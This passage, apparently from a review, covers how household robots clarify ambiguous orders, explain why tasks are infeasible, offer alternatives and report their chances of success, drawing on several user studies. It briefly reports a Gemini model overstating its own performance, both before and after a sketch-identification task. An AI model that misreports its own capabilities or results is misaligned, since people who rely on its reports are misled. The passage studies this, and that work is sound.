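| Both on the counter | Asks which one |
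| One on the counter, one on the high shelf | Says that it assumes the person means the one on the counter, adds that it can't reach the other, and sets off |
| Both on the high shelf | Says that it can't reach either |

The middle case is the most debatable. Jackson and Williams describe a robot that may pick up a plastic vase but not a fragile one. When told to get "the vase", the robot says it will get the plastic one and starts. They reason that a person acting in good faith probably meant the permitted object, and that another question would slow things down. But people often don't know how far a robot can reach, so a mug being out of reach is little evidence that they don't want it. They may even be asking because the mug is hard to get at. If the two mugs differ in a way that could matter, the robot should wait for a yes before it sets off. Jackson and Williams suggest waiting for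 confirmation where a wrong assumption would have serious consequences.

It makes sense to leave forbidden actions out of a clarifying question, because the robot should not appear to offer them. But leaving out every interpretation the robot has rejected can omit a useful option. If two blue mugs are on the counter and a third is on a shelf the robot can't reach, it should mention the third, because the person could take it down.

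To test the method, Jackson and Williams showed 80 people one of two videos in which a man alone in an office tells a robot to steal "the cash box". There are two cash boxes. In one video, the robot asks whether he means the green one or the red one. In the other, it says it can steal neither because stealing is forbidden. The table gives Bayes factors. A factor of 10 means the data are ten times as likely if the predicted difference exists as they would be if it did not.

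| Effect of refusing instead of asking | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| The robot seems more intelligent | 798 |
| Its response seems more appropriate | 7,691 |
| People think the robot would find the theft less acceptable | 12,924 |
| People themselves find it less acceptable for the robot to steal | 18.7 |

All four results support the method, though the last supports it least strongly. The factors measure the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the effect. The first video ends with the robot's question. If it had continued until the robot refused, the difference might have been smaller, though Jackson and Williams doubt it would have disappeared.

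The experiment tested a forbidden order, not an infeasible one. The same reasoning about relevance should apply when a robot asks a clarifying question about a mug it cannot reach. The person would answer a pointless question and get a wrong idea of what the robot can do, but their morals would not suffer.

### Putting the answer to use

Nam and colleagues showed how much the answers can matter by giving their planner, OntoPlan, ten ambiguous orders. It achieved what the person wanted in eight cases when a person answered its questions, but in only one when an automatic reply told it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. Ten tasks are few, but the gap is large. It is unsurprising, because only the person knew much of the missing information, such as which vase had been a present from Anna.

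With the automatic reply, OntoPlan still produced eight plans that would have run from start to finish. Seven of them would have done the wrong thing, so a plan can pass every precondition check and still be based on a misunderstanding.

The answers did not always match the options. Asked to bring "the thing that broke while cooking yesterday", OntoPlan asked whether this was a kitchen drawer or a vegetable basket, and the person said that it was the oven. OntoPlan coped with this, but a robot that accepts only the options it has listed could not have used the answer. The robot may also not have checked the new object, and an oven, for example, may be too heavy for it to carry. After every reply, the robot should therefore rewrite the order with the new information and test its feasibility again, even if it tested all the original readings.

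*Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second check to a robot arm with a learned policy. The robot uses a small vision-language model to ask questions until it can write a complete instruction, such as "put the apple on the plate" instead of "put the fruit on the plate". It then checks whether the object is there and either passes the instruction to the part that controls movement or refuses. Across 11 real tasks with 20 trials each, the robot succeeded 82.7% of the time. The vision-language-action model π0, which received complete instructions from the start, succeeded 79.1% of the time, a difference well within chance. The conversation therefore reduced the robot's performance little or not at all.

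Lin and colleagues first taught the model to hold conversations, then trained the movement part while leaving the conversational part unchanged. When movement training changed both parts, the robot completely lost its ability to clarify orders. They tested refusal only with missing objects, so the tests do not show whether the robot would notice that an object is out of reach.

Their training conversations contain one to three rounds of questions, which is also a sensible limit for a household robot. A simple rule would be to ask again only if the last answer ruled something out. If two answers in a row change nothing, the robot should say what it would do by default and let the person object, or decline the task if a mistake would be serious.

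When an answer only narrows the options, the robot should ask about those that remain. If the person says "the one by the sink" and two blue mugs are there, the robot should ask which of those two they mean. In one of its two failures, OntoPlan didn't ask a second question. It had mistaken a playroom for John's room and found no pillows there. The person replied that John's room was a bedroom but didn't say which one, and OntoPlan went ahead with the wrong plan.

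Robots can also ignore information they have just received. In one of Liu and Yang's trials, a robot using a method limited to yes/no questions asked whether the person meant the object with the colourful pattern. The person answered by naming the medicine they wanted, but the robot asked the same question again.

People also make mistakes, sometimes because of the question. In another trial, a robot with a fixed camera could not see the requested medicine and asked the person to choose between two other boxes. The person chose one, and the robot selected the wrong medicine. A robot should therefore offer "neither" as an answer, especially if it has not searched everywhere.

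The robot can allow for mistaken answers by combining them with what it already believes. Suppose it gives the mug by the kettle a probability of 0.8, because the person usually drinks from it, and the one by the sink 0.2. The person says "the sink", and such answers are right 90% of the time. The probability that they want the mug by the sink is then:

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

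This is enough for the robot to bring a clean mug, but it should confirm the choice before any step it can't undo. Neither Terashima and colleagues nor Liu and Yang tested how well a robot recovers from a wrong answer or resolves a conflict between an answer and what it sees.

If a person insists on a request, the robot may have missed something. When the robot with the moving camera reported that the medicine was not in view, the person repeated the request, and the robot searched further and found it. A household robot that hears "No, the blue one" should likewise look again and remeasure the shelf. If the shelf is still at 1.6 m, another question would be pointless, and the robot should explain what prevents it from doing the task.

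## Explaining the obstacle and proposing an alternative

If the robot only says "I can't do that" about the blue mug, the person cannot tell whether its gripper is broken, it is busy or the shelf is too high. Depending on the reason, the person would need to have the gripper repaired, wait, or help the robot reach the mug.

### Five reasons to decline

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts an order. The table adds a refusal for each condition.

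| Condition | What the robot has to establish | Possible refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether it knows how to do the task | "I don't know how to make tea." |
| Capacity | Whether it is physically able, now and normally | "That shelf is too high for me." |
| Priority and timing | Whether it can do the task right now | "I'm carrying the laundry. I can get the mug in five minutes." |
| Social role | Whether it has to do this for this person | "Only Anna can ask me to open that cupboard." |
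| Permission | Whether the task breaks a rule | "I may not carry hot drinks to small children." |

When a robot refuses a task because it lacks the capacity, it should say whether the person can fix the problem. A person can free a jammed gripper and repeat the order, but repeating it is pointless if the arm is too short.

Briggs and Scheutz built these checks into DIARC, the robot software that later work on clarification requests also used. The software goes through them in this order:

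1. Is the sentence an order to the robot? If so, continue.
2. Does the robot know a script or plan for it? If not, it says that it doesn't know how.
3. Should the robot adopt the goal? If not, it looks up the fact responsible and gives that as the reason.
4. Has the attempt to carry out the goal failed? If so, it gives the recorded reason. If there is none, it says only, "Sorry, I cannot do that."
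5. If nothing has gone wrong, it says "Okay."

Step 3 covers social role and permission with one rule:

*obl*(α, φ) ∧ ¬*per*(α, ¬φ) ⇒ *goal*(α, φ)

The robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to achieve it and has no permission to leave it undone. A supervisor's order creates the obligation, and a risk of harm gives the permission.

In a demonstration, a small humanoid robot stood at the edge of a raised surface, and a person told it to walk forward. The order passed the first three steps, so the software started the action, which begins with a sonar reading. The sonar found nothing to stand on, the action failed, and the robot replied, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." When the person repeated the order, the robot had this fact in memory, so the safety rule stopped the order at step 3 and the robot objected that walking would be unsafe. The person then promised to catch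 the robot, which accepted this as an exception and walked at the next order.

The robot gave two different reasons at the same edge because it tests its physical ability only by starting the action. That order of checks would work badly for the mug, because the robot would say "Okay" and refuse only when it reached the shelf. A household robot should check whether a task is feasible before accepting it. It should also verify what it can of the person's reply. It has to trust a promise to catch it, but it can look at the counter if somebody says the mug is now there.

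The demonstration shows why a specific reason is worth giving, since the person could respond to the missing support but not to a bare "no". However, it is only a proof of concept, as Briggs and Scheutz wrote the explanations for each case by hand and had not yet tested the system with users.

An order can also fail several conditions at once. Zhu and Williams studied commands that both broke a norm and exceeded the robot's capacity, and varied how serious each problem was. The replies that participants preferred suggest that a robot should always mention the norm, while the value of also mentioning its capacity depends on the context. This fits the earlier example of hot tea for a toddler, where a robot that objects only to the height of the shelf could prompt somebody to lift the mug down.

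### Minimal conflicts and minimal corrections

Sometimes no single fact makes an order impossible. The person has several requirements, and the robot could meet each of them but not all together. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, describe such cases with two kinds of set:

- A minimal conflict is a set of requirements that no plan can meet together, although some plan would meet the rest if the person gave up any one of them.
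- A minimal correction is a set of requirements whose removal makes the remaining ones achievable, although removing only part of the set would not.

Suppose the person wants the blue mug from the high shelf, without anyone having to help and without the robot using a climbing aid. The home has a ramp to a platform 50 cm high. From there the arm would reach 1.7 m, enough for a shelf at 1.6 m.

| Requirements kept | Achievable? | How |
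|---|---|---|
| Blue mug, no human help, no climbing aid | No | – |
| Blue mug, no human help | Yes | The robot drives onto the platform |
| Blue mug, no climbing aid | Yes | Somebody lifts the mug down |
| No human help, no climbing aid | Yes | The robot leaves the blue mug where it is |

Each requirement can also be met on its own, because a plan that meets two requirements meets each of them. The only minimal conflict therefore contains all three requirements. The three minimal corrections each drop one requirement, so the person can give up the blue mug, accept help or allow the climbing aid.

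If there is no platform, the robot cannot bring the blue mug without help, whether or not the person allows a climbing aid. The minimal conflict shrinks to "blue mug" and "no human help", and the only corrections left are to drop one or the other. A robot that still mentioned climbing aids would send the person to look for something that isn't there.

Each minimal correction contains at least one requirement from every minimal conflict and no unnecessary ones. In a home with the platform, suppose the person also wants the mug within 20 seconds, but the trip takes a minute even if somebody hands the robot the mug at the shelf. "Blue mug" and "within 20 seconds" then form a second conflict. Giving up the blue mug resolves both conflicts. If the person insists on it, they have to give up the time limit and either the ban on help or the ban on climbing aids. If the robot explained only the problem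 with the shelf, somebody might lift the mug down, and the robot would then have to report that it still could not meet the time limit.

### "Why is it impossible?" and "How could it be made possible?"

Fouilhé and colleagues use these sets to answer questions in a conversation. If somebody asks why a task is impossible, the system looks for the minimal conflicts. If they ask how to make it possible, it looks for the minimal corrections. For the mug, the answers might be "I can't reach the shelf without help or something to climb on" and "I could bring it if somebody helped me or if I could use the ramp."

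The system can also answer questions about a plan it has already proposed. Suppose the robot offers to bring the green mug, with no help and no climbing aid, and the person asks, "Why not the blue one?" The system takes the conflict that contains the blue mug, removes the mug, and gives the rest, the bans on help and climbing aids, as the reason. People seem likely to ask such questions, judging by *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021). In that study, 15 people were shown plans and asked 168 questions, about 90% of which were about why the plan did one thing rather than another. They were asking about plans that worked, though, not about refusals.

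A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, identifies the type of question and puts the answer into everyday words, while a planner computes the conflicts and corrections. This division is sensible because a language model working alone may give a plausible reason unrelated to the obstacle. GPT-4.1 mini can still misread the question or garble the answer. It identified both the type and the subject correctly for 91% of a sample of 100 questions, but Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure how faithfully its answers conveyed the computed explanation.

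In a test of the system, 131 people had to plan a family's afternoon. They had 19 possible goals, each worth a number of points, and not enough time for all of them. One group of 66 could type their own questions or pick suggested ones. The other 65 chose from a fixed list of questions and got answers from templates. Both groups had 15 minutes.

| Measure | Conversation | Templates |
|---|---|---|
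| Average score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the best possible score | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

People in the conversation group found the explanations significantly more helpful than the template group did, but they didn't plan significantly better. Those who asked more questions in the conversation group tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but there was no such link in the template group. This is weak evidence that the conversations helped, because keen participants may both ask more and plan better. An earlier study had already found that explaining conflicts works better than not explaining them, so the new one is mainly about how to deliver the explanations.

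The afternoon task had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections, far too many to list in an answer. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that any one of them is enough to answer a question, so the system can choose those most relevant to the person. A household robot should choose with particular care, because people may not ask again. In the study, half the conversations ended after one question and one answer.

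### Excuses: what would have to be different

A minimal correction shows the person which requirement to give up, but often they would rather keep all their requirements and change the robot's surroundings. In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) look for "excuses", which they define as changes to the initial state that would make an impossible task possible. For example, a robot that has to tidy the kitchen but finds the door locked could say that it could do the task if somebody unlocked the door.

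Their work grew out of a household robot whose camera sometimes failed to detect an object on a table, so the planner could not find a plan. An excuse may therefore also add an object to those the robot knows about. If the robot says, "I could do it if there were a blue mug on the counter," the person may reply that there is one, behind the kettle.

Some changes do not count. An excuse may not weaken the goal, and it may not alter facts that could fulfil the goal directly. Otherwise the robot could always say that it would succeed if the person already had the mug. Göbelbecker and colleagues rank the remaining excuses in three stages:

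- An acceptable excuse contains no unnecessary changes. If it is enough to move one key, the excuse should not move two.
- A good excuse is one that no deeper excuse explains. "I could bring the mug if I were holding it" is acceptable, but the robot could pick the mug up itself if it were on the counter, so "if the mug were on the counter" is better.
- A perfect excuse is a good excuse with the lowest cost, where engineers set the cost of each change.

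Excuses can also be circular. In one of their examples, a robot has to get into room 1, but rooms 1 and 2 are both locked, and each contains the key to the other. The robot could solve the task if room 2 were unlocked or if it had the key to room 2. Either change would let it bring about the other, so the definition accepts both as good excuses.

For the blue mug, the definition awkwardly ranks "if the shelf were lower" as a better excuse than "if the mug were on the counter". If the shelf were within reach, the robot could move the mug to the counter itself, so the first excuse explains the second. The second does not explain the first, because moving the mug does not lower the shelf. Setting a high cost for moving the shelf would not help, since costs only decide between excuses that are already good.

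The definition favours facts that the robot cannot change, so it is good for identifying the cause of a problem but less useful for deciding what the person should do, since few people would rehang a shelf to make a mug easier to reach. The robot can use both results by naming the shelf's height as the reason and suggesting moving the mug to the counter.

Finding an excuse is about as hard as planning if the robot can assume only a limited number of new objects. Without that limit, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an excuse exists.

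### Naming the step that cannot be reached

Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, object that an excuse tells people what would make a task possible without giving them an intuitive reason why it is impossible now. People tend to break a task down into intermediate goals, so their system names the first necessary one it cannot reach. In their example, a taxi service refuses to pick up four people in one car. Any solution would require the car to hold three passengers at some point, but a new city rule allows only two.

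An impossible task has no plans from which to read off the necessary steps. The method gets round this by leaving out facts until plans appear:

1. Find the simplest version of the task that is still impossible. For the mug, the system can leave out the green mug and the counter, but not the reach of the arm.
2. Leave out one more fact so that the task becomes possible, and list what every plan has to achieve, in order. If the robot ignores its reach, every plan includes being at the shelf, then holding the blue mug, then the person having the mug.
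3. Put the fact back and find the first item on the list that the robot can no longer achieve. It can still get to the shelf, but it cannot hold the mug.

The robot could then say, "I can get to the shelf, but I can't pick up the mug, because it's at 1.6 m and I only reach 1.2 m." This explanation gives the one fact the person had probably not considered and leaves out irrelevant details about the kitchen.

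The method also works when the person suggests a solution. If they say "Use the ramp", the system adds the ramp to the task as a requirement and repeats the three steps. If the platform is only 30 cm high, the robot can reply that it would get onto the platform but would still be 10 cm short. The calculation is sometimes too slow for a conversation. On standard planning problems, average times ranged from 0.8 seconds to about six minutes, depending on the domain. The mug task is small, so it should be at the fast end.

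Sreedharan and colleagues asked people to choose between explanations in a written dialogue about delivering a package. In one experiment, with 39 valid responses, people could choose the unreachable step alone, the unreachable step with one failed plan as an example, or a list of three failed plans. About 5% chose the list. In another, with 60 valid responses, a single failed plan replaced the list, and about 75% chose an explanation that included the unreachable step.

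Two of the three options included the unreachable step, so people choosing at random would have picked one of them 67% of the time. With 60 responses, the second figure could easily differ from that by chance. The experiments support short explanations over long lists, but they provide little evidence that people prefer an unreachable step to a brief example. They also didn't test which explanation people understood best.

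### Choosing an alternative

A robot that has explained the obstacle may have several alternatives to offer. Three things matter in the choice: how close the result would be to what the person asked for, how likely the robot is to succeed, and how much effort the person would have to make. A simple way to combine them is to rate closeness and effort on a scale from 0 to 10 and calculate:

score = closeness × probability of success − effort

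The estimate of 0.684 for fetching the green mug also applies to the blue mug once it is on the counter, if both mugs are equally easy to grasp. The other numbers in the table are made up for illustration.

| Alternative | Closeness | Probability of success | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the green mug | 6 | 0.684 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Bring the blue mug after somebody in the kitchen has lifted it down | 10 | 0.684 | 2 | 4.8 |
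| Bring the blue mug after the person on the sofa has lifted it down | 10 | 0.684 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Bring the blue mug with the help of the ramp | 10 | 0.30 | 0 | 3.0 |

The best alternative depends on whether anybody else is in the kitchen. If nobody is, asking the person on the sofa to lift the mug down is a poor suggestion, because once they have gone to the shelf and picked it up, they can probably carry it back without the robot's help. The request would make more sense for somebody who can reach the shelf but has trouble carrying things.

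The score doesn't include how much damage a failure could do. Including it would weaken the case for the ramp most, because a robot that falls off a platform may cause more harm than a broken mug.

Closeness is the hardest of the three to estimate because it depends on why the person wants the mug. Almost any clean mug will do for drinking tea, but the green one won't do if the blue one was a present and the person wants to show it to a visitor. When the robot doesn't know the purpose, it can ask the person to choose between the two best alternatives: "The blue mug is too high for me. Shall I bring the green one, or could Tom lift the blue one down?" The robot also learns something about the purpose from the answer and can use that next time.

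### Why a robot should announce a substitution

Thierauf and colleagues built a robot that chooses between plans and talks about its choice. If several plans reach the goal, it takes the one with the highest estimated probability of success instead of the shortest one. In one demonstration, the researchers jammed its gripper, which made gripping almost certain to fail, and then told it to pick up a caddy. The robot could also scoop the caddy by hooking and lifting it, which is normally less reliable. It said, "I don't think I can pick up, but I can scoop the caddy," and scooped it up without waiting for a reply.

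In another demonstration, the robot was told to pick a gear. It took the one it was more likely to grasp successfully and said only "OK." This seems right too, because the instruction left the choice open and the person got what they asked for.

How much a robot needs to say therefore depends on what it changes. If the change stays within what the order allows, the robot can act without announcing it. If the robot uses an unexpected method to reach the same result, as with the caddy, a brief announcement is enough unless the method adds risks. If the person would get something different from what they asked for, the robot should announce the change and wait for approval.

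Suppose the robot silently brings the green mug instead of the blue one. The person may conclude that it misheard the order or cannot tell blue from green, or that the blue mug is broken. They might repeat the order more slowly, which would not help. They also lose the chance to correct the robot. If their daughter has moved the blue mug to the counter since the morning, hearing "The blue mug is too high for me" would prompt them to say so, and the robot could look again. And because they don't learn that the shelf is out of the robot's reach, they will probably put the blue mug back there.

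One sentence about the mug takes only a few seconds of the person's time, and if the robot brings a mug the person doesn't want, it has to make a second trip. But if the robot also commented on every choice of grip, people would soon find it unbearable and stop listening to the announcements that matter.

A robot should be careful about the reasons it gives. After its jammed gripper failed to grasp a screw, one robot explained, "I cannot fetch the screw because grasping does not grasp." This is accurate but almost useless, because it leaves out the jam. The robot can name the jam only if somebody has labelled its records of earlier jams. When researchers cut the power to its motors, it correctly concluded that it could no longer fetch anything but could not identify the cause. It should then report what it has observed, for example that its arm has stopped responding, and leave the diagnosis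 to the person.

### How people react to refusals

Thierauf and colleagues showed 20 people videos of the robot with the jammed gripper responding in five different ways to the order to pick up the caddy. The participants rated their trust in the robot on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the robot does | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Tries, fails and says nothing | 2.33 |
| Tries, fails and says that it cannot pick up the caddy | 2.73 |
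| Tries, fails and says that its gripper is jammed | 3.82 |
| Says beforehand that it can't pick up the caddy, then scoops it when told to | 4.01 |
| Says beforehand that it can't pick up the caddy but can scoop it, and does so | 4.53 |

The last three responses scored significantly higher than the first two, but did not differ significantly from one another. The second and third rows give the clearest comparison, because the robot fails in the same way and only the explanation differs. Naming the cause raised trust by about a point, but admitting the failure without a reason made no significant difference. In the last two rows the robot also gets the caddy, so those scores reflect its success as well as what it says. Participants ranked the robot in the last row first for ease of operation, proactivity, interaction and understanding. But all of them saw the silent failure first, which may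 have made the other responses look better.

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, asked 54 people to rate robots in ten short written scenarios. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate that exceeds the robot's rated capacity. The robot either complies despite the risk, refuses and expresses concern that somebody could get hurt, or refuses and offers a safer alternative, in this case fetching a dolly. Each participant read all ten scenarios, each with one of the three responses chosen at random.

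| Response | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Complies | 2.84 |
| Refuses with concern | 6.11 |
| Refuses and offers an alternative | 6.20 |

People also judged the refusals with an alternative to be the safest and those with concern to be the most empathetic. These results are a limited guide to how a robot should decline an infeasible order. No robot in the study gave a plain refusal, so the high scores may come from refusing a dangerous order at all, whatever the wording. All the orders were unsafe, so refusing them protected people, which declining to fetch a mug from a high shelf would not do. The order to lift an overloaded crate comes closest to being infeasible, but the robot that complied did lift it. The participants were also young, with an average age of 22, and most lived in Ukraine.

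Derner cites *Should Robots Comply with Our Instructions or Intentions?* by Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), which found a preference for a robot that tries something over one that refuses. This is compatible with the earlier finding, despite the apparent conflict, because trying has very different consequences in the two cases. A robot should not try to carry boiling oil past a child, but looking for another mug does no harm. For infeasible orders, the preference for trying is probably the better guide, since these orders are mostly harmless and refusing them does not benefit the person.

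This preference does not justify reaching for the blue mug anyway, because in the videos by Thierauf and colleagues, the robot that tried, failed and said nothing earned the least trust. People seem to value an attempt that gets them closer to what they want, which for the mug means offering something the robot can do. Participants in Kuzmenko and Shvai's study also gave high ratings to refusals that included an alternative. *Beyond Justification* (Briggs and Wasylyshyn, 2026) likewise suggests that adding something constructive to a refusal may make a robot seem more trustworthy.

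If this is right, engineers should treat a bare refusal as a small error. Derner's loss matrix assigns no penalty to declining an infeasible order, whether or not the robot offers an alternative. A variant that doubles the penalty for declining a clear order does the same. An operator could split "decline" into two actions and add a penalty of, say, 0.5 for refusing without offering a feasible alternative when the robot has one. This would give the robot an incentive to look for an alternative before refusing.

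## Telling people how well the task is likely to go

Suppose the person might accept the green mug. The robot estimates a 0.684 chance of delivering it, so it would probably fail about three times in ten. If it says so before setting off, the person can let it try, clear some space on the counter or fetch the mug themselves.

### Questions before, during and after a task

Frasca and colleagues built a system that lets a person ask a robot about its performance at any stage of a task. They demonstrated it on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, with a dance of seven simple movements. The robot draws its answers from its software's records of actions and goals.

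| Stage | Question | What the robot consults |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Does it know how to dance? | Its database of actions, for one that results in having danced |
| Before | How does it dance? | The list of steps in that action |
| Before | How likely is it to succeed? | The success probability stored with the action or, if there is none, the product of the probabilities of the steps |
| During | What is the current, previous or next step? | A tree of the actions for this goal, with the status of each |
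| After | How likely is it to succeed next time? | The stored probability, updated with the latest attempt |

A robot questioned during a task has to decide how much detail to give. A robot fetching a mug may be picking it up, closing its gripper and turning a motor all at once. Frasca and colleagues have the robot name the top-level step, in this case picking up the mug, but they note that a goal lasting days or weeks may need a different rule.

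If somebody asks for the chance of success halfway through a task, this version of the system still gives the figure for the whole task. For example, once the robot is holding the green mug, only the carrying step is left, which has a 0.90 chance of success, but the system would answer 0.684. After a task, the robot can report its new success probability but cannot yet explain why an attempt failed.

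In the demonstration, the robot gave its chance of dancing successfully as 0.9. The instructor told it to dance, paused it to ask about the steps, and then let it finish. When asked again, it answered 0.91667. One success would produce this increase if the original 0.9 had the weight of five earlier attempts, since (0.9 × 5 + 1)/6 = 0.91667.

The demonstration shows that a robot can answer all these questions in ordinary language from one set of records. Because the researchers set the 0.9 by hand and the robot danced only once, it does not show that the answers are accurate. It also does not show whether such answers help people decide what to ask of a robot.

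### What people want to know beforehand

In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied people who mostly had little or no experience of robots. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or who repeatedly failed checks that they had read the information. The remaining 101 judged 16 real manipulation tasks, such as closing an oven door and stacking cups, taken from published tests of three learned policies, including OpenVLA.

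For each task, participants saw the request, a picture of the robot before it moved and up to four kinds of information. They rated how confident they were that the robot would succeed and whether they would be comfortable with it doing the task in their home. Then they watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. Every participant saw all 16 combinations of the four kinds of information, including none, each with a different task.

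The table shows the four kinds of information for a request to move a bottle of green tea to the refrigerator door. The related task was putting a can of soup in the refrigerator. The last column gives the share of participants who agreed at the end that each kind was useful for deciding whether to use the robot.

| Information | Example | Found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | 1 time in 5, or 20% | 79% |
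| Estimated failure | Trying to pick up something other than the tea | 63% |
| Success rate on a related task | 4 times in 5, or 80% | 84% |
| Failure on a related task | Grasping the can, then halting | 71% |

Each kind of information made people feel better able to assess the robot, and success rates helped more than descriptions of failures. People were also more comfortable with the robot when its success rates were high. Descriptions of failures did not make people more comfortable, but they are still worth including, because someone who hears that a robot may drop a vase can stand ready to catch it.

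Only the estimated success rate improved people's predictions of the outcome, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. They would have been right about 66% of the time, the average success rate of the 16 tasks, if they had always predicted success, and about 76% of the time if they had predicted success whenever the estimate was above 50%.

Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring. Participants rated their confidence rather than making a yes-or-no prediction, and Sheidlower and colleagues counted them as predicting success only if they agreed that they were confident the robot would manage the task. Any other answer, including a neutral one, counted as predicting failure. But people may also trust a high estimate too much. When they reported the highest confidence, the average estimate was only about 76%, which means roughly one failure in four.

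The success rate on a related task was the most popular kind of information, but it did not significantly improve predictions. This may be because tasks that look similar to a person can differ greatly in difficulty for a robot. Three members of the laboratory had paired the tasks by the skills they required, but in the published list, the success rates within a pair differed by 30 percentage points on average. For example, one robot put away the soup four times out of five but succeeded with the tea bottle only once in five. Across the 16 tasks, a higher success rate even tended to go with a lower rate on the related task (a correlation of about −0.5). Some of this is chance, since most rates came from five attempts, and in nine cases the related task's rate came from a different policy.

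In their written answers, 31 people preferred real data and 30 preferred estimates. Nineteen said the value of real data depended on how similar the tasks were. Others asked for information the study had not included, such as how long the task would take or how bad a failure could be.

The researchers also had 14 people watch a real arm put soup cans on a shelf in a university lobby. Most found all four kinds of information useful. There were no significant differences between the kinds, but a study this small could have detected only large ones. Seeing the robot in person seems to have made the possible damage more vivid, and one participant worried about a can falling on their ceramic tile floor.

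The study's main limitation is that the robot made no estimates. Sheidlower and colleagues presented measured success rates as the robot's own forecasts and used the same rates to decide how often a participant would see a success, so the forecasts were perfectly calibrated within the study. A real robot's forecasts will often be wrong, and the experiment did not test how people respond to wrong forecasts.

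### When the robot's estimate is wrong

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), the robot made its own forecasts. The 155 participants guided a simulated robot across a map with hidden craters. They could let it drive, steer it themselves for a small penalty, or abandon the task. Before some of the tasks, the robot simulated the drive 100 times and reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good".

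Teams lost the robot significantly less often with these reports than without any, apparently in part because people gave up more of the difficult tasks. People's stated trust in the robot did not rise significantly. A forecast can therefore help people decide when to rely on a robot even if it doesn't make them trust it more. Some participants received randomly chosen reports, which would have shown the effect of bad forecasts, but Conlon and colleagues left the random reports out of their tests of failures and trust.

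Work on AI advice provides more direct evidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles. After each answer, participants saw a suggestion from a simulated AI system, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. Half of the suggestions were wrong. When confidence was high for right suggestions and low for wrong ones, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. When this was reversed, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

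Both kinds of mismatch did harm, because people tended to accept wrong suggestions that came with high confidence and reject right ones that came with low confidence. With a household robot, people might let it carry an heirloom that it then drops, or fetch a mug themselves when the robot could have brought it.

The 20-point gain is probably more than a robot could achieve. In that condition, the confidence labels separated right from wrong advice perfectly, whereas a robot that gives a well-calibrated 70% chance of success still fails three times in ten. Each puzzle also appeared under the same condition for every participant, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

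Poor self-assessment can also make people trust a machine less, even when it does its job just as well. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), people labelled images with two classifiers that were both right 80% of the time. Each asked for help when it expected to be wrong, but one predicted its own errors much more accurately. Trust in that classifier was about 34% higher in the first group of eight people and 52% higher in the second. The first group also took over from it needlessly on about 4 of 50 images, compared with 9 for the other classifier. All 16 participants were engineers and scientists at the company where the researchers work, so other people may react differently.

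None of these experiments measured trust after a physical robot gave a wrong forecast. They do suggest that overconfidence and excessive caution both have drawbacks, and people may take a while to notice either. A robot that always says it will succeed "9 times in 10" but succeeds only 7 times in 10 still has a 34% chance of completing its first three tasks.

A language model should not make up the robot's chance of success. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an older version of Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had got 14 right. Newer models may estimate their own performance better, but a robot that keeps records does not need to rely on those estimates. The language model can put the answer into words and take the number from the records, as the system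 by Frasca and colleagues does.

### After a failure

A single failure does not prove that a forecast of a 70% chance of success was wrong, but the robot should still acknowledge the failure. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve picture puzzles with a real robot that failed on purpose in three of the six rounds. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to close its gripper. Afterwards it either said nothing, apologised and said something might have gone wrong, or apologised and named the error. When it named a misplaced piece or a failed grasp, it also corrected the mistake.

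After those two failures, people trusted the robot significantly more if it had acknowledged the problem. Trust did not differ significantly between the vague apology and the specific one, even though only the specific one came with a repair. In the jammed-gripper videos of Thierauf and colleagues, by contrast, admitting a failure helped only if the robot gave the cause. The apology and the request for the person's help may explain the difference. After the freeze, no response affected trust significantly, perhaps because the robot had already resumed its work.

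People's expectations of a robot may affect how they respond when it explains a failure. In *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (2025), people watched videos that gave them high or low expectations of a robot and then saw it fail. Explaining the failure improved their opinion of one robot, Furhat, especially if their expectations had been low, but made little difference for another, Pepper. A modest forecast might also make people more receptive to a later explanation, but the experiment did not test forecasts.

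Later successes also help restore people's trust in a robot. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 326 people bet money either on a robot putting a plastic bottle in the bin or on a coin toss. People who had seen the robot fail went back to betting on it after watching it succeed, even though it had not apologised or explained the failure. This suggests that one failure need not do lasting damage to people's trust in a household robot.

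### Choosing the words

A designer must first choose between a percentage, a frequency and a verbal label. Labels such as "good confidence" are easy to understand, but people may disagree about what they mean. Fregosi and colleagues note that researchers have treated 75% as high confidence in one study and medium in another. Labels can also hide differences that matter. In the earlier calculation, offering the green mug was worthwhile only if the plan's chance of success was above about 0.65, and "fairly confident" could describe a chance on either side of that.

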